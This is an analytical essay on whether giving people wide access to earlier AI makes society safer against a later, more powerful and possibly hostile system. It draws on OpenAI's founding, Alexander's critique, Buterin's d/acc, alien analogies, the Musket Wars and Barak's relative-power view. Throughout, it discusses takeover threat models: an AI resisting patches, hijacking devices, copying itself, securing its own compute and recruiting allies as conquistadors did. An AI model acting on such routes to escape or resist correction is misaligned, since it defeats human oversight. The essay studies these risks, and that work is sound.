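# Wide access to earlier AI as preparation for a more powerful system: the argument and its limits

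## The claim, its terms and where it came from

Some AI researchers and executives expect companies to eventually build a system that outdoes people at nearly every kind of thinking. Some of them also fear that it could act against humanity, either because it pursues its own goals or because its owner is hostile. One response is to restrict powerful AI to a few careful groups. Others argue that giving ordinary people, firms and public bodies early access to moderately capable AI makes the world safer, because society will then know how AI behaves and have defences running by the time a dangerous system arrives. The founders of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, gave a version of this argument in December 2015, and a critic answered within a week.

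### Earlier AI, the later system and wide access

*Earlier AI* means systems that are useful for attack and defence but could not overpower society on their own. They may be at the *frontier* (the most capable systems that exist at a given time) or well behind it. The *later system* is a much more capable AI that may be hostile because of its own goals or its owner's.

*Wide access* means that most people and organisations can use a system. A company can provide it by running the model on its own machines and offering it as a public service, which lets the company watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI (2024) counted its free version, which it said hundreds of millions of people used every day, as broad access of this sort. A company can also provide wide access through *open weights*, which means publishing the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced.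 Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, the company can no longer use those controls, and nobody can recall the model.

In *staged access*, a developer gives a system to chosen users first, such as the maintainers of widely used software, and to everyone else later. This uses what Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. How a system is released matters because an argument that works for a service its owner monitors may fail for weights that anyone can download and retrain.

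*Safer* means a lower total chance of catastrophe, both in the years before the later system and when it arrives. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in the years before, and *q* the chance that the arrival causes one if none has happened by then. The total is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 1% and *q* is 20% when few people have access to AI, for a total of 20.8%. If wide access tripled *p* to 3% but cut *q* to 15%, the total would fall to about 17.6%. With *q* at 15%, wide access would remain safer until *p* reached about 6.8%. The harm or good a policy does before the later system arrives is therefore not enough to show whether it is safer overall.

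### Two worlds and six premises

The claim is that total risk is lower if most people and organisations can use earlier AI than if a handful of companies and governments keep it to themselves. It compares two worlds that start with the same laboratories, frontier systems and laws, and differ at first only in who has access. Any later difference counts as an effect of access, including the flaws that hospital technicians use the AI to find, the frauds that criminals use it to commit, and the revenue that a laboratory earns from it and spends on the next model. For the claim to hold, six things must be at least roughly true.

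1. The harm that a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to what it meets. A fox that would empty an open henhouse does little against one with a sound fence and a latched door.
2. Wide access turns into working defences before the later system arrives. A smoke alarm protects nobody while it sits in its box.
3. Defence gains at least as much as attack from the same AI. A ladder serves the householder who is fitting locks to the upstairs windows and the burglar who means to climb through them, and the street gets safer only if the locks win.
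4. The harm that people suffer on the way is smaller than the protection they gain. Learner drivers cause crashes, and a town puts up with some of them for the sake of having competent drivers later.
5. Wide access does not bring the later system forward by more than it speeds preparation. A restaurant that hires cooks to be ready for opening night has gained nothing if their wages force it to open a month sooner.
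6. The earlier AI stays on the defenders' side. A guard dog that answers to the burglar's whistle is worse than no dog, because the household has stopped locking the door.

The premises depend on one another. The amount of protection to weigh against the harm done before the more powerful system arrives depends on how much of the access is used to build defences, which in turn depends on how many years defenders have. But rejecting one premise doesn't always mean rejecting the whole proposal. Someone who thinks attackers gain more from AI than defenders do might still favour staged access, which gives defenders a head start.

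### Claims that sound similar

Much of the debate over open AI is about money, convenience and independence from large companies. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin said that when people run a model themselves, nobody else can withdraw or change it, their private data stays private, and they can adapt it to a particular job. He added that these advantages apply only to models small enough to run on consumer hardware. They are good reasons to want such models, even if spreading the models has no effect on the risk of catastrophe.

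Wide access to AI is also a separate matter from the speed of its development. Effective accelerationists, who belong to a technology industry movement that wants progress to go as fast as possible, often favour openness too, but either policy can be adopted without the other. A government could halt work on more capable systems and release every existing one, or a laboratory could develop new systems quickly in secret and release nothing. Access may still affect speed, through money or shared ideas, so the claim needs a premise about timing.

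The claim is most easily confused with the idea that many superintelligences of equal power would hold each other in check. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and told 80,000 Hours that it makes sense on any ordinary theory of politics but could easily be unstable. He reasons that the ratios of power between AIs stay fixed if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential.

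If each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own power and one system starts 10% ahead, its lead reaches 83% by the time the other has grown fivefold. By the time the other has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as powerful. Buterin's worst case is a sudden step, in which whoever first finds some large improvement uses it to find all the others before anyone else does. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks power is more likely to stay spread out, because returns to intelligence are less than proportional, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and competitors stay close together.

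The claim about preparation does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. It concerns one stronger system facing a society with many weaker ones, so it could hold even if superintelligences would never balance each other. Very fast growth in AI capability would still weaken the claim, because defenders would have had little time to prepare and their tools would be far behind the new system.

### OpenAI's founding and Alexander's reply

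In May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it might be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email is the first in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December the two men became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

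The sentence originally included a limit, "as is possible safely". The phrase appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, and in the copy of the press release in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015). The word "safely" left the founders room to withhold things.

Musk and Altman were more explicit when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed them about OpenAI. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces the exchange. Musk described two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and the other a small number, and said that many was probably better. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and said that it would be open source, usable by everyone instead of by Google alone. Levy asked whether that would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that humanity keeps bad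 actors in check because most people are good and act together, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad one. He was more afraid of a single AI, vastly stronger than everything else, going wrong with nothing to counteract it.

Altman's answer already included the idea that danger depends on relative power, and he assumed that the AIs would stay loyal to the people using them. But he meant to release everything, including the superhuman system, rather than spread weak systems before a strong one arrived, so he had to rely on a balance among equals. The argument from preparation requires less, because its supporters can favor spreading the earlier AI and still want the later system kept under guard.

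Alexander replied on 17 December with a parable. Some elites of the 1920s, worried that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, and send the instructions to every household. When the bomb fails, it usually blows up the hemisphere. Alexander complained that Musk and Altman had worried about who would use a superintelligence but had skipped the question of whether anybody could. In a second example, Dr. Good tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral skips the testing and so wins any fair race. The best hope is that the ablest researchers all join Dr. Good and get far ahead. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the designs and switch them on at once, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* informs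 much of the essay, later examined this objection about timing in detail.

Much of Alexander's case rests on what he called a hard takeoff, a very fast jump in what an AI can do. In his example, a program is as clever as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. If AI develops like that, giving everyone an AI is pointless, because almost no time passes between the first useful system and one that nobody controls.

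He argued for the possibility mostly from biology. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. He imagined a scale of the evolutionary work behind each brain, with nematodes at 1 and modern humans at 100. He put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and *Homo erectus* at 99.9, so nearly all the differences that matter in practice lie in a narrow band at the top. The last steps also looked easy to him, because they came from changes such as a bigger brain. The width of the birth canal limits brain size in humans, but computers have no comparable limit. Once researchers had the principles for cow-level intelligence, the rest might need little more than extra simulated neurons.

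The analogy is suggestive but does not prove much. Human brains changed little between the spear and the bomb while shared knowledge grew, so that stretch of history is poor evidence for a sudden jump in intelligence itself. The years since 2015 have also included a window of the kind Alexander doubted. By early 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using AI, and no superintelligence was in sight. A jump could still come after a slow start, in which case it would matter what people had done with the window.

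A slow takeoff weakens his other argument less. When Google Maps sends a driver over a cliff, Google patches the program, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist the patch, and tests on a cow-level system may reveal little about how a superhuman one will behave. Both problems affect whether AI stays on the defenders' side. Alexander conceded that if AI improves gradually and people can adjust it along the way, control over AI becomes the main worry and OpenAI's model "makes the most sense". He and Altman disagreed largely about whether AI would develop that way.

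They also weighed the alternative, a monopoly on AI, differently. Alexander considered the reasons to fear one and found none comparable to extinction. He argued that rivals had outcompeted Microsoft after people feared it would own the internet, that governments break up companies that grow too strong, and that humanity would survive even under Google's rule. This will not reassure anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction.

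The essay reached OpenAI's founders almost at once. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the link and warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a court exhibit. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, fairly summarised Alexander's point about hard takeoff and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

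The one-word answer became news in 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for becoming a closed company. OpenAI published the email in its defence, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reported. On an undated mission page, OpenAI likewise told readers to expect formal processes for keeping technologies private where safety was in doubt. Within a month of the launch, OpenAI's leaders had moved, in the terms set out above, from something like open weights for everything towards a public service.

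### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, an essay of late 2023, Buterin instead proposed a philosophy he calls d/acc, or defensive acceleration. According to *AISN #27*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, the *d* stands for defence, democracy, decentralisation or differential technological development (speeding up some technologies relative to others). Buterin wanted to speed up work on protection against pandemics, computer security, physical infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, and tools that help people find out what is true.

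A year later, Buterin (2025) restated the idea in *d/acc* with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears. Software updates let pocket air testers detect it, laboratories anywhere can soon make a vaccine from open instructions, and filters already clean most indoor air. About 60% of people follow simple advice, and the outbreak dies out within two months. AI has a small part, as an assistant on the user's own device that picks restaurants with safe air. Most of the protection comes from the filters and testers and does not depend on good people or good AIs being in charge.

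Buterin explicitly distinguishes this from spreading AI in general. He argues that decentralising progress without regard to whether it helps attack or defence may avoid a dictatorship, but where attack is easier than defence, it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking power as a protector and keeping it permanently. Supporters of wide access have to hope that general-purpose AI will favour defence and that users will turn it into protection. Buterin's argument relies much less on those hopes because he chooses the protective tools directly. It still requires society's strength to make a difference when a hostile AI arrives, and he matches defences to the ways such an AI might take over: computer security against hacking, biological defence against an engineered plague, and better information tools against manipulation.

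Someone also has to pay for the chosen tools. Buterin admits that avoiding central control interferes with many ordinary business models, and that the leading projects in most of these fields are proprietary. Much of his 2025 essay is about new ways to fund work that benefits everyone but is hard to sell.

The objection he found most compelling was that there may be too little time. His critics in AI safety said that fifty years would be enough to build all this, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that. Speeding up the good technologies would therefore not be enough without slowing the bad ones. He largely accepted this argument if time is short. His preferred rule is legal liability for those who use AI, and perhaps also for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give those owners a reason to secure it.

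If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips might need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. He would exempt consumer hardware, and he had told 80,000 Hours that a promise not to regulate models that run on it might win over some opponents of AI regulation. His position therefore combines free access to small models with limits on the largest ones. He regards the limits as temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

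## The comparison with preparing for aliens

Buterin chooses his defences by working out how a hostile AI might attack. People who want to spread general-purpose AI sometimes argue from a comparison instead. Suppose astronomers find a spaceship that will reach Earth in about twenty years, and they can't tell what its crew wants. Most people would want the world to have better medicine, computers, factories and weapons by the time it lands. They would also want many countries, firms and households to have them, since nobody could know where trouble would start. A much more capable AI may likewise arrive some years from now, with intentions that nobody can foresee. Those who make the comparison conclude that people should want earlier AI to be as widely available as possible before then.

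The comparison with aliens seems to appear mostly in forum comments. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, one commenter asked a sceptic to grant that the model would not destroy the world, and then to suppose that aliens would arrive at some unknown date. The commenter argued that humanity would "obviously" be better able to defend itself if everyone on Earth had GPT-5. They also gave an extreme case, arguing that the world would be in far more danger than ours if a law held all technology at an Amish level for several thousand years, until a small group broke it and secretly built a superhuman AI.

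The sceptic asked what GPT-5 would do against aliens. The best answer came from another participant, who imagined a later model, still less capable than people, that could run robots doing 90% of the work of making more robots. If human labour is what limits production, the same workforce could then make about ten times as much, including bunkers, telescopes and spacecraft. But a few large manufacturers could supply most of that, so the answer supports using AI in industry more than giving it to every household.

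Logan Zoellner made an argument that doesn't involve aliens and depends more directly on wide use, in a comment on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Altman's plan to raise money for chip factories. He pointed out that in most stories of sudden takeover, the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking) gains power by finding some new technology before anyone else does. Zoellner imagined a world where everyone already has a team of AI agents that manage their money, guard them against hackers and do research in physics and biology. Those agents would have explored many of the same routes to new technology, leaving less "free-energy" for the AGI to exploit.

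### What the story establishes

The ship story supports a conditional claim. If the landing date is fixed, the tools obey their owners, and the owners don't use them to do each other much harm, then having better tools before the landing lowers the risk. The exception is a crew so far ahead that the tools make no difference.

There is reason to prepare for an alien crew even without proof that it is hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew has a one in ten chance of being hostile, and that preparation cuts the chance of catastrophe in that case from 50% to 40%. Preparation then lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is a lot when the catastrophe is the end of humanity.

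The story is a weaker guide to who should hold the tools. Someone could accept all of it and still want only armies to have the missiles and only licensed laboratories to have the gene synthesisers. The outcome is also less clear than the story suggests, even in a world that has used AI for years. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes a large part of life well before it is superhuman. The post argues that this is more likely to end well overall but not unambiguously safer, because the earlier AI will already have caused huge economic and social changes.

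### Other aliens in the debate about AI

Most writers who compare AI to aliens want to show that it deserves attention. In a May 2014 article in *The Independent*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superior alien civilisation telling us that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that people would hardly tell it to call when it got here, yet that was more or less how people were treating AI. They wanted more research into the risks. They did not propose giving everyone access to AI as preparation, and their comparison is as consistent with tight restriction as with wide access.

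Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, compared AI to aliens that have already landed. He said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that people have not quite noticed because the aliens "speak very good English". An essay in Big Think also begins with an alien species heading for Earth, then reveals that the species won't be coming from a distant planet.

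The economist Wim Naudé applied the ship argument to actual extraterrestrials, arguing in Daily Maverick (2024) that halting AI could leave humanity defenceless against an AI from another civilisation. His argument needs an estimate of how likely such a visit is, and nobody has good evidence on which to base one.

The blogger Dynomight's 2025 essay *Y'all Are Over-Complicating These AI-Risk Arguments* uses aliens to make a very simple case for worrying about AI. It describes a ship carrying thirty aliens. They bring no better technology and breed about as fast as people do, and no more ships are coming, but each alien has an IQ of 300. Dynomight thinks that nobody could be sure this would turn out fine, and that an AI of that intelligence may arrive within a few decades.

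Dynomight agreed that a reader's proposed version was more alarming, but worried that it gave people more to dispute. For instance, if the AI can copy itself, a sceptic can answer that physics limits how fast anyone can build computers. Dynomight wanted the scenario with the fewest assumptions, whether or not it was the most likely.

Some readers found the comparison too tame. In a discussion on the programmers' site Hacker News, which frontpage reproduces, one commenter wasn't worried that thirty such aliens would take anyone's job. Others replied that somebody rich might clone them, or that within ten years they would run a computer company that beat its rivals on price and performance. Another reader thought the real danger was a robot with an IQ of 300 that obeys its owner without question, since the owner might be anybody.

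A reader replying directly to Dynomight came closer to the argument from preparation. He expected the aliens to be mostly helpful for about two hundred years, with the risk growing as their numbers neared 100,000. By then, he thought, people would probably have altered themselves to be about as capable as the aliens. He wondered whether humanity would become any stronger by isolating itself from more intelligent life. Dynomight answered that setting policy requires comparing risks and rewards, which the minimal argument doesn't do.

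Well-equipped humans could most easily handle aliens who had no better technology. If the aliens' only advantage were that they think better, tools that help people think would directly reduce it. The outlook is less encouraging if the aliens also have better technology.

### Changing the story

Suppose the crew is ten years ahead of Earth. People can recognise and partly match its weapons and medicines, so a decade of improvement might close the gap. If the crew is ten thousand years ahead, the same improvement might achieve nothing. To use invented numbers again, a world that doubles its strength catches up with a visitor that was twice as strong, but a visitor that was a million times as strong is still half a million times as strong. The premise that harm depends on relative power can be true in both cases, but it supports wide access only if the gap is small enough for earlier AI to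 change the outcome. The gap would be small for most modern armies facing North Korea, and enormous for the armies of 200 years ago if they faced North Korea's present army.

Now suppose that the ship flies faster the more tools people build. Then the premise that wide access speeds preparation at least as much as it hastens the later system could be false. If people with few tools add one unit of preparation a year and the ship takes twenty years, they have twenty units when it lands. If better tools let them add two units a year, they come out ahead as long as the ship still takes more than ten years. If it takes eight, they have only sixteen units, fewer than they would have had with the slower tools. This calculation overstates the benefit of better tools, because some preparations can't be hurried much. If a country needs five years to replace the transformers in its power grid, an AI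 that can design new ones in an afternoon wouldn't shorten that by much.

This problem came up in the LessWrong thread. Zoellner thought that building more chips early would make progress gradual and so safer, and a commenter who disagreed replied with two thought experiments. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, a very powerful AI would exist tomorrow and nobody would have had time to adjust. If instead everyone hibernated for twenty years, the AI would arrive twenty years later and people would be no better prepared. So neither an earlier date nor a later one is safer in itself. To help, a policy has to speed up defences more than it speeds up the dangerous system, and many people think that a shortage of chips is a large part of what holds that system back.

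Zoellner conceded that he might have got carried away and said his real views were close to Buterin's. He still maintained that a cap on the size of training runs, if it lasted a decade or more, would make it easy for a rogue group to leap past everyone else.

Hadshar and Lintz give a better reason to accept some hastening in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They think a year during AI takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so it can make sense to give up some time before takeoff to get more time during it. Similarly, five years with the alien ship's engines in view might teach people more than ten years of guessing. But bringing the landing forward by five years without gaining anything in return would only leave people with less time to prepare.

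The comparison also changes if the crew is inside the world's computers and can give orders to the tools. Then the premise that earlier AI stays on the defenders' side fails, and every tool that people added may be used against them. The sceptic in the GPT-5 discussion used this to reverse the Amish example, arguing that a superhuman AI in a world without technology would be confined to one large computer with nothing to take over, while in a world full of partly intelligent machines it could hijack billions of devices. This probably overstates how safe the Amish world would be, because people can work for an AI too, and people without computers would have trouble working out what it was doing. The objection is still serious for anyone whose defences all run on similar software.

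In *AI Systems Are Being Taught to Master the Game of Humans*, from Imagining the Digital Future, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg considers an intelligence that emerges on Earth far more dangerous than one that arrives from afar. He calls this difference the "arrival-mind paradox". Aliens would have to learn how people think, while developers train AI on an enormous record of what people write and do.

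Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* describes such an arrival from the visitors' side. Humans discover that they live in a simulation run by slower and less intelligent beings, who send them a grid of data a little at a time. The humans have years between deliveries to study the data. They work out the physics of the world outside and escape before their makers understand what is happening.

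The story vividly illustrates how little warning the people outside might get, but it depends on that difference in speed. A critic discussing the animated version of *That Alien Message* objected that people collectively will tend to have more computing power than the AI until it has taken over part of the world, so it would not have thousands of years to run its experiments. If so, computers that stay under human control are part of the defence, and it matters a great deal how many would end up working for the AI instead.

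All these versions assume that the ship is coming. If it comes only when somebody summons it, people can also choose not to. The argument for wide access likewise assumes that the later system will be built, so it gives no reason to reject the option of never building it. Altman doubted in 2015 that anyone could prevent it from being built, and one country's restraint does little good if another can build it. But that is a political judgement, and the comparison with aliens doesn't support it. Wide access could even make refusal harder. Open weights, for example, might give a group most of what it needs to build a stronger system, so many more people would have to agree not to build one.

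*X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* rejects the comparison between AI and aliens partly on the grounds that people can shape an AI in ways they could never shape a distant civilisation. If so, time spent making the later system trustworthy might do more good than the same time spent on defences. Wide access to earlier AI could help with that work too, if it lets more people study how such systems go wrong.

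The last change to the comparison is that people who own the new tools may use them against one another during the twenty years before the aliens land. The premise that harm along the way is smaller than the protection gained then has to account for real harm, and history gives some idea of how large that harm can be.

### Muskets in New Zealand

Hawking said in 2010 that a visit from aliens would probably go the way Columbus's landing went for Native Americans. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) replied that humanity has only its own history as a guide, which gives no template for meeting entirely different beings. The same caution applies to any lesson for AI. But past contacts between human societies can at least show what happened when a people acquired a powerful tool some decades before a stronger power arrived.

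Māori communities began to get muskets from traders in the early nineteenth century, well before large-scale British settlement, which followed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. A few guns did not guarantee victory. In about 1807 Ngāpuhi, a northern people, took some muskets to Moremonui, where Ngāti Whātua ambushed them and beat them badly. Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi leader who survived the battle, sailed to England in 1820 and came home through Sydney the next year with several hundred muskets. Within about two years his forces had won major victories as far south as Waikato and Rotorua, mostly against people who had few guns or none.

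Their neighbours rushed to buy muskets with flax, pigs and potatoes. By the 1830s most groups had guns, and raids became less one-sided. Nobody kept a count of the dead in what are now called the Musket Wars. Common estimates start at about 20,000, and some run to 40,000, from a population that may have been around 100,000 before the wars. That would be a fifth to two fifths of all Māori, but the population figure is uncertain, and introduced diseases were killing people in the same years. Historians also disagree about how far muskets caused the wars, since many of the quarrels were older and potatoes provided the food for longer campaigns.

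In 1835 two Māori groups with guns, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, landed on the Chatham Islands, where about 1,700 Moriori lived under a law against killing. The invaders killed perhaps a sixth of the Moriori and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only about a hundred remained.

The spread of muskets probably did help to end the wars, and a supporter of wide access could say that the worst killing came when some groups had guns and others did not, so uneven access was to blame. But peoples without guns got them largely because their neighbours had attacked or threatened them. Any policy that spreads a weapon through trade is likely to lead to a similar period of uneven access, and the Moriori never became an armed people. AI offered as a public service could reach everyone much faster than muskets did, which might shorten the dangerous period or bring its harms all at once.

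Māori also gained real protection, because decades of fighting with guns changed how they built their fortified villages, or pā. When war with the British broke out in the north in 1845, the chief Kawiti built pā with trenches, shelters against artillery and covered firing positions. At Ōhaeawai that July, the British attacked and had about a hundred men killed or wounded within minutes. In 1864, at Gate Pā near Tauranga, about 1,700 British troops attacked some 230 defenders after a heavy bombardment and suffered more than a hundred casualties. These defences worked in the sense that the claim about wide access requires, and they came from long practice with the earlier weapon.

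Muskets and earthworks made British conquest slower and more expensive, and perhaps won some Māori communities better terms, but they could not make up for Britain's numbers, money and steady supplies. Settlers outnumbered Māori by about 1860. During the Waikato war of 1863–64, the British and colonial forces grew to more than 12,000 men, while many Māori fighters had to go home to plant and harvest. Some Māori fought on the Crown's side, sometimes partly because of grievances from the Musket Wars. About seven weeks after Gate Pā, British troops caught Māori at Te Ranga before they had finished their trenches and killed more than a hundred of them. The government then confiscated more than a million hectares of land.

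The trade also drew the British in to some degree. In 1830 a British captain, in exchange for a cargo of flax, carried the chief Te Rauparaha and his warriors to Akaroa for a surprise attack. The scandal helped persuade Britain to send an official Resident in 1833. This is a minor example of preparation bringing the stronger power closer, though British settlement had many other causes.

Nobody can say whether the protection was worth the deaths, because there is no New Zealand without muskets to compare against. The comparison also understates AI's risks, since AI could change sides by itself or help design better AI, which a musket cannot do. It understates AI's benefits too, because muskets are good for little besides killing and hunting, while the same AI that writes a scam can help a hospital find security flaws in its software. The case does show that the harm during preparation can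 be enormous, and that people can build excellent defences around a weapon and still lose.

### Small forces that won

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, takes a darker view of contact in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque used a few ships and at most a couple of thousand men at a time to take ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

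Kokotajlo argues that these men had a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled among themselves. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents' but not vastly better. An AI might therefore take over without a huge lead if it was good at finding allies and choosing its moment. Most of the army that besieged the Aztec capital was indigenous, and Pizarro arrived just as a civil war between two Inca brothers was ending.

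Afonso is an awkward case for the argument from preparation because his opponents already had gunpowder, and Malacca's defenders had artillery. If having the earlier tool was not enough for them, handing out AI may not be enough either, unless people can also act together and recognise when a newcomer is playing them off against each other. Wide access might help by making more people familiar with how AI persuades and deceives, but it could also give each faction a new weapon for its existing quarrels.

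Critics replied that Kokotajlo had given too little weight to disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the final siege, and an epidemic may have killed Atahualpa's father and set off the Inca civil war. Kokotajlo accepted part of this and added that such conquests may be possible only in times of chaos and disruption. That makes the comparison less frightening for a stable society, but society might not be stable if earlier AI has just disrupted it.

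Disease explains much less of Afonso's success, because his opponents had been exposed to the same illnesses for centuries. But his conquests were also smaller. The Portuguese took ports and sea routes and did not overthrow Asia's great land powers. Ming fleets drove Portuguese ships away from southern China in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese workshops were soon casting copies of the Portuguese guns.

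## Whether danger depends on relative power

Ming China could drive off the Portuguese partly because it was far stronger than a single port like Malacca. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applies the same principle to AI in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay in which he speaks only for himself. He argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its strength relative to everyone else, not on its absolute strength. If he is right, people with good AI might be safe from a system that would have overpowered earlier generations.

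### North Korea, then and now

Barak says Kim Jong Un is probably one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived, using the field's term for an AI whose aims conflict with what people want. North Korea has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and probably chemical and biological weapons. Barak thinks that with these weapons it might well have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person.

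To apply this to AI, Barak treats intelligence roughly as an amount of compute, the processing power of computers, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. At present the police, armies and others who keep the peace have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states, and he thinks this advantage maintains order. AI will multiply what both sides can do but may help one more than the other, so the safe ratio of defenders' to attackers' resources could change. He still expects order to survive as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'.

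He doubts that very large attacks would become easy. Killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, so the effort an attack takes may rise faster than the damage it does. He thinks that in many famous attacks, including Pearl Harbor and 11 September 2001, the defenders could have used more intelligence than they had. He adds that the attackers might have called off many such attacks if they had predicted the results better, because the attacks rarely helped their cause. That last point is less reassuring about an AI, which might have a goal that an attack would achieve.

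North Korea is better evidence for the general principle than for Barak's optimism. Other countries contain it largely by threatening retaliation, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only on an adversary that can perceive threats and will change its behaviour to avoid punishment. Once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy, a government may have nothing to threaten it with. An AI can also multiply much faster than North Korea's population, by running a new copy on any suitable machine it controls. North Korea's opponents outproduce it many hundreds of times over, but they haven't disarmed it and can't promise to stop every warhead, so absolute power matters a good deal for the most destructive weapons.

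The danger depends on an AI's motives as well as its strength. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an enormous gap in power does not guarantee catastrophe. It starts with people who can credibly punish a hostile AI, then weakens their position step by step. First the AI becomes too strong to punish but still has to compete with rivals for what humans produce. Then it has no rivals, and in the worst case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that expected to live off human output for a long time would have a reason to keep people alive.

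The larger difficulty with the case for wide access is that Barak, like Altman in 2015, is picturing a world where many parties have superintelligence. He writes that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed".

### People with tools against an AI with plans

Barak and Edelman had already argued, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), that people facing a hostile AI would have AI of their own. Stories about losing control of AI often leave this out and resemble a chess match between a machine and an unaided human. Some of the AI that people had would have short-term goals, meaning that it produces something a person can judge on its merits, such as a program or a bridge design. A hostile AI would need long-term goals, and would have to carry out strategies that take years and that nobody can judge with confidence until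 they have played out. The contest that matters is therefore between people with short-term AI and an AI with long-term plans, which may have short-term tools as well. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and one run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage.

In this analysis, people would lose control only if somebody built powerful AI with long-term goals and such systems were so much more useful than AI with short-term goals in several key fields that any country or company without them fell badly behind. Otherwise, a hostile AI would face people whose tools were nearly as good as its own.

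Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because the world is hard to predict. An advanced weather model easily beats a simple one over the next few days, but for a date months ahead neither does much better than the historical average. They think economics and politics are much the same, and that beyond some point extra intelligence adds almost nothing. They see a sign of this in the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and the chief executives of large companies only about 0.85, though the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

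The Swedish data are weak evidence about AI. They show whom companies choose from the narrow range of human ability, and are little help in predicting what a far more capable executive could do.

The essay also makes an argument about training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, teaches little when the reward comes only after a long chain of actions, any of which may lead to a dead end. Suppose, for illustration, that each action has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt. About 37% of attempts with 100 steps would survive, but only about one in 23,000 attempts with 1,000 steps. This obstacle has proved weaker than it looked in 2022, when reinforcement learning had few successes outside games. Buterin noted in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the length of the tasks AI could complete on its own had recently been doubling about every seven months. Even so, carrying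 out a plan to take over a country is much harder than finishing a long programming job.

A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that gives it a large advantage, whereas the essay would have to show that no such plan exists, which it can't do by citing general tendencies. The AI might not even need a long-range plan. Cortés could not have foreseen two years of Mexican politics, but he did well by taking allies and opportunities as they came. A system that reacts quickly and is good at hacking and persuasion could do the same, and defenders would have just as much trouble predicting where it would strike.

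The argument is still right that a comparison of power should include people's tools. If foresight counts for little, the outcome depends on hacking, engineering and persuasion, so the quality of each side's tools matters.

### How far behind defenders can be

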